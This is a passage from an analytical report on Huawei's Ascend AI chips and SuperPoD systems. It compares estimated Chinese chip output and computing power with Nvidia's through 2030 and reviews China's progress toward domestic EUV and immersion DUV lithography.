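| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | On sale |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 planned in 2025; 1,024 shown in 2026 | 1.0 | 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 15,488 planned in 2025; 4,096 launched in 2026 | 1.1 in the 2025 plan | 2027 |
| Nvidia Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | 0.9 | On sale |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 | Late 2026 |
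| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

Huawei brought its chips forward but made its systems smaller. 董 reports that the Atlas 950 it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describe the new limit of 4,096 chips per system as an upgrade from 1,024 in the previous generation. Huawei (2026) says the new system, the Atlas 960E, provides 8,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits, which in 2025 it had planned for the Atlas 950, a generation earlier. Huawei may still release the larger 960 system, which Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, still lists at 15,488 chips, but its release is too uncertain to assume in a forecast.

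According to Epoch AI, the design joins 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, then connects eight pods through another layer of switches to reach 8,192. The machine Huawei showed was the size of one pod, which suggests that it lacked this last layer, the most difficult one.

By published specifications, an Atlas 960E still has more than six times the 4-bit speed of a Rubin rack, though it uses 57 times as many chips. Large systems suit models called mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many parts. An operator can spread those parts over thousands of chips so that each chip holds less of the model. The messages between chips are small, so low-bandwidth links slow the system less.

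Distance between chips slows most other work more. In Nvidia's racks and the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI says Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so traffic between distant chips has to share switches and may be slowed by congestion. Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how fast half the system can send data to the other half.

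Copper cables can't carry such fast signals far, so large systems also need optical links, which add cost, use power and sometimes fail. To address this, Huawei's Atlas 960E design converts electrical signals to light within a few centimetres of each chip. Huawei says that 5,500 of its new optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip.

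Huawei's claims about the benefits for training don't fit together well. 杨 reports its statement that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in a cluster of ordinary eight-chip servers, and its simulation in which SuperPoDs improve utilisation 2.75 times. Utilisation here is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work on the model. If communication takes 40 percent of the time, eliminating all of it would make training at most

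1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times as fast

A gain of 2.75 times would require communication to take at least 64 percent of the time, or the system to save time elsewhere too. Another Huawei executive, quoted by 李, gave a much more believable gain of 1.75 times, saying that utilisation in a cluster of 100,000 chips rises from 20 to 35 percent.

Customers are buying the smaller systems. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs. 董 thinks these are Ascend 950 systems, but 杨 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) say they use the 910C. The 910C is more likely, because 1,000 full-sized 950 systems would contain about as many 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

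Nvidia plans to connect 576 chips with Rubin Ultra in 2028 and perhaps 1,152 with Feynman. It could connect thousands, but its chips are faster than Huawei's and can do much of the same work inside one rack, so it has less reason to accept the extra failures and uneven speeds of a larger system. Connecting even 72 chips caused manufacturing problems with Blackwell.

### Stacked logic

Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of logic on top of another, for the years after 2030. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many fit above each square millimetre of the package. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, which saves time and power. Huawei also hopes to put memory directly above logic, so that data could enter through the die's whole surface instead of only along its edges. Large chips now run short of room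 for connections because a die twice as wide has four times the area but only twice the edge.

Manufacturers stack logic using hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly, because the solder bumps used in HBM are too large for the number of connections needed. Huawei is starting with its Kirin phone processors. It says the first folded Kirin, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41 percent less power and reaches a 13 percent higher clock speed.

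Huawei's targets for Kirin, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, are:

| Year | Density |
|---|---|
| 2025, before folding | 155 |
| 2026 | 238 |
| 2030 | 292 |
| 2031 | 400 |

Two full layers at the 2025 density would give 310, so Huawei needs three layers or a denser process to reach 400. It describes the 2031 target as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Huawei's counting method probably overstates density, because engineers who opened a 2025 Kirin chip estimated the density of SMIC's N+3 at only 113.

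The first folded Ascend is the 990, in 2030. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and use about 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Yield is also a serious problem if the factory bonds whole wafers before cutting them, since a bad die then ruins the good one it lands on. With the illustrative yields used for SMIC earlier, and no bonding failures, the share of two-layer stacks that work would be

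- **Kirin phone chip (137 mm²):** 0.70² = 49 percent
- **Die the size of an Ascend 950's (400 mm²):** 0.35² ≈ 12 percent
- **Die near the largest printable size (800 mm²):** 0.12² ≈ 1 percent

A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but placing dies one at a time is slower. Either way, a folded chip stacks two layers of silicon in the same package area, so LogicFolding can make an individual Ascend much faster but doesn't get more transistors out of SMIC's wafers.

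China can still buy most of the machines needed to make a folded Ascend. American controls don't cover hybrid bonders, but stacking three or more layers would require the same restricted copper-filling tools as HBM. Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, got about 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, but for now a folded Ascend would probably depend on foreign machines.

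Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic two years earlier, in its 2028 Feynman chip. It expects Feynman to use TSMC's 1.6 nm process and have the equivalent of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. That would be nearly four times the density of an unfolded Ascend chip on N+4, and more than Huawei's target for its phone chips in 2031.

### CANN and the speed that users get

All these figures describe what the hardware could do with perfect software. The software divides a model's work among the chips and schedules data transfers to keep the arithmetic units busy while data moves. If it does this badly, the chips sit idle much of the time. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature.

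The effect of software can be larger than that of a whole generation of hardware. In SemiAnalysis tests cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Nvidia's chips perform well partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding their bottlenecks. Huawei has had fewer demanding users, and its earlier chips had to be programmed in a style incompatible with code written for CUDA. The 950 uses some of its scarce silicon to support CUDA's style as well.

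The clearest evidence from a Chinese laboratory is DeepSeek's failure to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips. Training a model is harder than running a finished one because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. A company running a finished model needs far fewer chips and can tune its software for that one model. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

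Huawei is trying to close the gap by making all of CANN open source and supporting PyTorch and vLLM, which developers already use to build and run models. At the 2026 conference it said that CANN had more than 5,000 active developers a month and that 61 percent of them worked outside Huawei, the first time outsiders were the majority. That is only about 3,000 outside developers, but export controls give them a strong reason to persist, and any improvement they make applies immediately to the Ascend chips that customers already own. If better software and networks raised utilisation from 20 to 35 percent, existing clusters would do 75 percent more work.

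## Estimates of Ascend output and total computing power, 2024 to 2030

Huawei's roadmap gives the speed of each Ascend chip but not how many the company makes. Estimates range from 200,000 to more than 800,000 chips for 2025 and reach as high as 2 million for 2026. Even the highest figures give Huawei only a few percent of Nvidia's computing power, so the disagreement affects comparisons with the United States less than its size suggests.

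### Chips made in 2024 and 2025

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares estimates for 2024 and finds that most of them agree. SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both put shipments of the Ascend 910B at 450,000, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000. The *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. The paper's own estimate is 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 of the newer 910C, slightly below SemiAnalysis's total of 507,000 Ascends.

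Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest, saying in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The highest is from IDC, a market research firm, which estimated after the year ended that Huawei had shipped 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, which implies about 300,000 for 2025.

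| Origin of the estimate | Date | Evidence | Ascends in 2025 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | Official statement | 200,000 | McGuire |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | September 2025 | Press report | About 300,000 (910C only) | The Japan Times |
| Bernstein | 2025 | Analyst estimate | 700,000 | You and colleagues |
| *Wall Street Journal* | April 2025 | Press report | More than 800,000 | TrendForce |
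| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Supply model | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| Epoch AI | About the end of 2025 | Synthesis of other estimates | 800,000 | You and colleagues |
| IDC | April 2026 | Shipments in China | 812,000 | Khaleej Times |

The estimates differ partly because the sources count different chips. The figure of 300,000 excludes the 910B, of which Epoch AI counts about 200,000 and Bernstein 350,000. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), overlooked this when he argued in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that 300,000 was close enough to the Commerce Department's number to support it.

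You and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. That can't be literally true, because China made almost no HBM in 2025, so the count would be close to zero. The department could have meant chips with logic dies from SMIC, regardless of where their memory was made. If so, its figure is compatible with a total of 800,000 chips, most of them built with TSMC's dies.

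Estimates are higher when they count dies instead of finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis as predicting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's own report gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. McGuire seems to have cited the 2026 forecast as the one for 2025.

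The best-supported total for 2025 is about 800,000. Four sources give nearly the same number, but they aren't all independent, since Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C. IDC's figure deserves the most weight because IDC published it after the year ended. It could be slightly high for the 910 series if IDC included Huawei's smaller chips.

### The forecast that left out the 950PR

The Japan Times described a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The 600,000 910Cs would take 1.2 million of these, and the remaining 400,000 would be enough for 200,000 two-die Ascend 950s or 400,000 single-die 910Bs. The plan therefore came to between 800,000 and 1 million chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends is much larger. Those chips all have two logic dies, so they need about 3 million dies.

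Earlier that month, Patel and colleagues had forecast fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's later estimate, broken down by memory source, shows which part of that forecast was wrong.

The table also converts the chips into H100e, counting each Ascend 950 as 0.51. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which gives about 0.79.

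| Chip and memory source | Chips in 2026 | H100e | Patel and colleagues' view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 379,000 | Too slow for leading models |
| 910C, HBM left from 2024 | 280,000 | 221,000 | Stockpile gone by the end of 2025 |
| 910C, stockpile saved by smuggling in 2025 | 150,000 | 118,000 | Smuggling possible but unmeasured |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | Enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs |
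| 950DT, HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | Excluded from the forecast |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** | **About 880,000** | **Fewer than 1 million** |

The forecast excluded new foreign memory, so a fair test should also exclude the smuggled HBM. The total is still 1.27 million without it, but drops to 520,000 without the 950PR as well. The forecast was therefore right that HBM would be scarce, and its figure for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's. Its main error was the assumption that Huawei wouldn't sell large numbers of a chip without HBM.

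The forecast looks better when measured by computing power. You et al. estimate that the Ascend chips made in 2025 had the combined computing power of 530,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000. Without the 950PR, the chips made in 2026 come to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, even with the smuggled memory, so all of Huawei's growth in 2026 comes from the 950PR.

Half of the 1.5 million therefore depends on a single plan. In March, RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, carried a report in which two insiders gave the figure of 750,000 and said that mass production would begin in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. Shipping 750,000 chips in six months would mean 125,000 a month, compared with a monthly average of about 67,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025. At that rate, a two-month delay would push 250,000 chips into 2027.

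Weak demand is unlikely to hold Huawei back. The insiders said that ByteDance and Alibaba both planned to order the 950PR, and that technology companies liked its better compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA software. The shortage that Huawei admitted in September 2026, as Peddie reported, also suggests that demand is strong.

Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on these estimates. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At the prices quoted at the start of the year, 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $5.7 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 320,000 950DTs would bring in another $6.4 billion, which leaves nothing for the 950PRs. Total revenue would be about $12 billion only if large customers pay much less than these prices, Huawei delivers most of the 950DTs in 2027, or it makes fewer chips than estimated.

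Since CXMT's HBM is also late, 1.5 million is probably near the top of the plausible range for 2026. If a third of the 950PRs and half of the 950DTs with Chinese memory slip into 2027, Huawei will finish about 1.1 million.

### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is 3.8 percent of that, and would be at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's ranges. Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and its average chip is six to seven times as powerful.

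In this estimate, Huawei's chip output nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but the chips' total computing power rises by only two-thirds. The average Ascend's computing power falls from 0.66 H100e to 0.59 because the 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C it replaces.

McGuire did a similar calculation in December 2025 with two sets of assumptions. The median case used the high end of the public estimates McGuire had collected, and the generous case used twice that figure. In both cases, Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027.

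| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, generous case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The *Wall Street Journal* and SemiAnalysis had already published totals of 800,000 or more for 2025 when McGuire described the generous figure for that year as double the highest public estimates. IDC later confirmed the number, so the generous case for 2025 is now the realistic one. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 falls halfway between the two cases.

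Both models put Huawei at about 4 percent in 2026, despite very different volumes. McGuire's 2 million Ascends would be worth about 1.3 million H100e, almost 50 percent more than Epoch AI's total. But McGuire also assumes that Nvidia makes more chips, worth roughly 32 million H100e if Huawei's share is 4 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 23 million. These differences nearly cancel, so the agreement doesn't confirm either estimate of Huawei's volume. It comes mostly from the gap in performance between the chips, which both models take from the same published specifications.

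Huawei's share falls in McGuire's model because Nvidia grows faster. In the generous case, Huawei's computing power would triple between 2025 and 2027, from about 630,000 to 2 million H100e, while Nvidia's would grow about eightfold. Huawei has since improved its prospects for 2027 by moving the Ascend 960DT to the first quarter, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports. If half of the 4 million chips were 960s, at about one H100e each, Huawei's share would be 3 percent instead of 2. But the 960s would require far more memory, so Huawei might not be able to make 4 million chips.

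In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million Ascends in 2027 to reach parity. If 30 percent of dies and 75 percent of packages worked, McGuire estimated, this would take 11 million wafers. That is more than 900,000 a month, over eleven times the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have that year at 7 nm and below. The calculation favours Huawei by assuming it can combine any number of weak chips without losing performance.

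### The outlook to 2028 and 2030

For 2028, Epoch AI estimates only what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. It estimates that the expected output of CXMT and XMC would be enough for just under a million H100e, about 1 percent of Nvidia's production of nearly 100 million. That is roughly a million Ascend 960 chips, since each equals about one H100e.

The 1 percent counts only chips with Chinese HBM, whereas the 4 percent for 2026 also includes the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggled memory. Chips with Chinese HBM make up only 121,000 H100e of the 2026 total, or about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output. That percentage doubles in two years, even though Nvidia's production quadruples.

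Huawei's output in 2028 will probably be higher than the model's estimate. It could make another 2 million chips like the 950PR, which would double its share to 2 percent. By the earlier rough figures for memory and logic, those chips would take about 13,000 wafers a month from CXMT and 8,000 from SMIC, so neither company's capacity rules this out. Smuggled memory could raise output further. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supply to it in 2028. That would raise its output to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

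In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory in 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e. This assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 16 PFLOPS of 4-bit speed and 384 GB of memory. Huawei hasn't published specifications for that chip, so Epoch AI extended the trend of speed doubling each generation. At about 4 H100e each, the total would be 3 to 4.5 million chips.

Logic production might also be an obstacle by then, along with memory. At the illustrative SMIC yields used earlier, and with a fifth of packages failing, one wafer gives about 20 working Ascend 950s, or 10 H100e in total. The denser N+4 process might raise that to 12 H100e. Huawei would then need between 83,000 and 125,000 wafers a month to reach 12 to 18 million H100e. That is close to the 100,000 a month that Nikkei Asia's sources gave as the target for all of China's advanced chips, including those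 for phones. Better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but the scenario would still require a large expansion of both logic and memory production.

Even this output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. If Nvidia's production continued to double every year, as it does in Epoch AI's model from 2026 to 2028, it would reach about 400 million H100e in 2030. Huawei's output would then be 3 to 4.5 percent of Nvidia's, close to the current ratio.

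### Memory supply and compute per gigabyte

Epoch AI splits the gap for chips with Chinese HBM into two main parts:

Nvidia's lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in compute per gigabyte

The first part combines the number of wafers used for HBM with the share that ends up as functioning memory in finished chips. The second measures how much computing speed each company's chips have per gigabyte of memory.

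| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **About 200×** | **About 100×** |

In this model, China's memory makers close most of the part of the gap that is due to memory, but Nvidia moves to a much faster chip with a similar amount of memory. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to have 256 GB, slightly less than a full-sized Ascend 960, but more than nine times the Ascend's 4-bit speed. If Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte stayed at 2.7 times, its total lead would fall to about 30 times.

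The 2028 result depends heavily on that 256 GB figure. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra 1 TB of memory, but more recent ones say Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive. If Nvidia used 1 TB after all, which it has an obvious reason to avoid, it could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same supply of HBM. Its total lead over Huawei would then be about 25 times instead of 100.

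Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic from SMIC for every gigabyte. It would gain less from this than Nvidia, whose suppliers can provide far denser logic.

### Memory bandwidth as the measure

In an earlier comparison of Chinese and Western hardware, Epoch AI argued that a fair measure also has to include memory bandwidth, which H100-equivalents leave out. Huawei does better on bandwidth. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4 percent as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

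Those figures again leave out most of Huawei's chips. The H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second. All 1.5 million Ascends together have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's total. That is noticeably more than 3.8 percent, but of the same order of magnitude.

Accounting for software lowers Huawei's share. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that a 910C does 60 percent as much work as an H100, though its specifications imply 79 percent. If every Ascend lost the same proportion relative to Nvidia's chips, Huawei's share of useful computing power in 2026 would be about 3 percent.

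### Cambricon and other chipmakers

Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI chips shipped in 2025. By IDC's count, Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million in total:

| Company | AI chips shipped in China, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
| Others | About 340,000 |

Many of the chips from the smaller companies are probably weak. Digitimes expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025. It expects more than half of them to come from Huawei. The growth rate implies that Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 in 2025, not much more than Huawei shipped alone.

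Cambricon has the most ambitious growth plan of the smaller companies. Its target of 500,000 chips for 2026 is more than four times what IDC says it shipped in 2025. At most 300,000 of these would be its strongest models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware. Demand is strong, with revenue in one quarter of 2025 reaching fourteen times the figure a year earlier, and ByteDance accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders. But some of its growth would reduce Huawei's output, because the two compete for wafers and HBM.

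If Huawei makes 1.5 million of the 2.12 million chips in Digitimes' estimate, other companies make about 600,000. Even if those chips were as powerful as the average Ascend, they would add only about 370,000 H100e. China's total would then be 1.25 million H100e, a little over 5 percent of Nvidia's.

A comparison with Nvidia alone also leaves out other American companies. You et al. estimate that Amazon received about 2 million of its own Trainium2 chips in 2025, equivalent to about 1.3 million H100e, or two and a half times Huawei's output that year. Google and AMD add more to the American total. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared, the world's cumulative total had passed 15 million H100e. Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 was less than 5 percent of that.

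### Nvidia's view of Huawei

By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. McGuire and the host of ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider, called this patently false. They argued that Huang wanted permission to sell in China, and that American policy encouraged such claims. If the government lets companies export only chips slightly better than China's best, a company can sell stronger chips by persuading officials that Huawei's are good. McGuire also has a stake in the argument, having worked on technology policy in the administration that tightened the controls.

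Huang's remark is easier to defend if it refers to Huawei's chip designers. McGuire acknowledges that in 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, ahead of Nvidia's V100. TSMC manufactured it. Since losing legal access to TSMC, Huawei has fallen behind mainly because Chinese factories are limited in which chips they can make and how many.

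## Chinese lithography: prototype reports and expert timelines

Chinese factories could escape some of those limits with Chinese-made lithography machines. Immersion DUV machines made in China would let SMIC add 7 nm capacity without imports, and a Chinese EUV machine would let it print denser chips. In 2026 a Chinese company began making immersion DUV machines in small numbers. China's EUV machine is still a prototype that generates light but does not make chips. Forecasts for it range from 2028 to 2044, mostly because some refer to a first working chip and others to volume production.

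### How an EUV machine works

By the formula for the smallest printable pitch, DUV machines reach their limit at about 71 nm. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so its limit is

2 × 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 20 nm

An EUV machine could therefore print in one exposure the 32.5 nm wiring layer for which SMIC needs quadruple patterning.

ASML's machines make this light from tin. As Bits&Chips describes it, a carbon dioxide laser fires at microscopic tin droplets in a vacuum chamber and turns them almost instantly into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. The laser hits 50,000 droplets a second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*

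Even thin air absorbs EUV light strongly, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, which rules out lenses. The machine focuses the light with mirrors instead, and Mizoguchi (2025) gives the share that each one reflects as about 68 percent. After 11 mirrors, the share left is

0.68¹¹ ≈ 1.4 percent

Mizoguchi estimates that a machine needs a source of at least 250 W to process 100 wafers an hour. Only about 3.6 W of that would reach the wafer.

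The mask, which carries the chip's pattern, is also a mirror. During an exposure, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while a narrow strip of light sweeps the pattern across the wafer. The stage that holds the wafer must align each new layer with those below to within a few nanometres, for thousands of wafers a day.

ASML's greatest difficulty was the light source. IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* describes how its dimness held EUV lithography back for years. The mirrors seem to be harder for China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites two people who say the Chinese prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to get optics like those of the German company Zeiss, which needs months to make a mirror. An operator can make up for a dim source by exposing each wafer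 for longer, but can't make up for mirrors that distort the pattern. The date of China's first EUV chip therefore probably depends on the optics, while the brightness and reliability of the source matter more for volume production.

### ASML's path from prototype to commercial chips

ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype to chips that customers could buy. The 2001 and 2019 dates come from ASML's statement to Reuters, and the other dates come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

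| Stage | Date | Years since the first prototype |
|---|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 | 0 |
| Demonstration machines shipped | 2006–2008 | 5–7 |
| First full prototype of a production machine | 2010 | 9 |
| First machine for high-volume production | 2017 | 16 |
| First commercial chips | 2019 | 18 |
| Commercial 5 nm chips | 2020 | 19 |

Most of that time went into turning a working machine into one fast and reliable enough to earn money. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going, and ASML and TSMC engineers spent years solving problems together. Low and colleagues point out that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

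### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project had finished building an EUV prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government aimed to make working chips on it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's designs, and some worked under false names. ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen team failed to match that size, so it made its prototype many times larger to get more power, and the machine now fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Japan's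 Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Even if this machine makes chips, it won't make China's supply chain self-sufficient, because it relies on foreign parts.

Reuters' account of the prototype relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They are the source for the claims that it exists, produces EUV light and has trouble with its optics, and for the 2028 goal. Public records show that China is making a serious effort but don't confirm that the machine works. Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, now heads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The Changchun optics institute, which reportedly connected the light source to the prototype's mirrors, has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) reads the report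 more narrowly, as describing a prototype light source, which is only a first step towards a complete machine.

Reuters compares the 2030 date for a working chip from the prototype with the decade that analysts had expected China to need to match the West. Matching the West is a much later milestone, so the report gives little reason to move forecasts of volume production forward by as much as the comparison suggests.

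News since then has added little. In October 2026, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, from August, says that the prototype has not yet exposed a wafer. In June, a rumour spread that one of ASML's EUV machines was in China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes how the rumour was ridiculed. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

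### Langdao Silex and other light sources

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source that produces about 15 W. The company says 90 percent of the prototype's components are Chinese. The light source is still three to five years from mass production. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) lists output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

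The power figures below come from Mizoguchi, Bits&Chips, Pao, and Hummler, who works on light sources at ASML. Pao cites Chinese media for the figure on a light source built at the Harbin Institute of Technology.

| Source | Power |
|---|---|
| Langdao Silex prototype | 15 W |
| Harbin prototype | About 100 W |
| Needed for 100 wafers an hour | 250 W |
| ASML's NXE:3800E | Over 500 W |
| ASML's strongest source in industrial use | 600 W |
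| ASML's laboratory demonstration | 1,000 W |

If throughput is proportional to power, a machine with a 15 W source would expose about six wafers an hour. Running nonstop for a month, it would make about 4,300 exposures, enough for only about 430 wafers if a chip needs ten EUV layers.

A more powerful light source wouldn't be enough to print chips. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a lithography machine also needs mirrors, stages and other parts. Langdao Silex could keep to its schedule and still have no Chinese machine to put its source in. A weak source can also be useful for inspecting masks or testing photoresist, so selling one by 2031 wouldn't necessarily mean that China was close to printing chips with it.

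Two Korean experts make a similar point in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says that a Korean company, Esol, could also claim to have made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but this would mean little for commercial production. Ahn thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. Jo reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn does think China could manage a one-off demonstration, according to Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*.

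Other Chinese teams are trying different ways to make EUV light. Lin's team uses a solid-state laser in place of ASML's carbon dioxide laser and converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Tom's Hardware considers roughly 5.5 percent necessary for commercial use. The Harbin source creates its plasma with an electric discharge, and Pao cites analysts who think this method would be hard to scale to much higher power. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* compares China's discharge source to 15-year-old Western technology. Only one EUV machine with a discharge source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011.

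Researchers at Tsinghua University want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference, but that remains an academic project. China has also announced a machine that draws circuits with an electron beam and needs no mask. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, the machine is far too slow for volume production because it draws point by point. Huawei's LogicFolding stacks two layers of logic to make chips denser without EUV.

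### Chinese immersion DUV machines

China is much further along with immersion DUV, the older technology that SMIC already uses. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making these machines. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has taken in engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

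Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July and that factories had begun to test them. The term "mass production" therefore overstates Aishengna's progress. Potkin's single source said that the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

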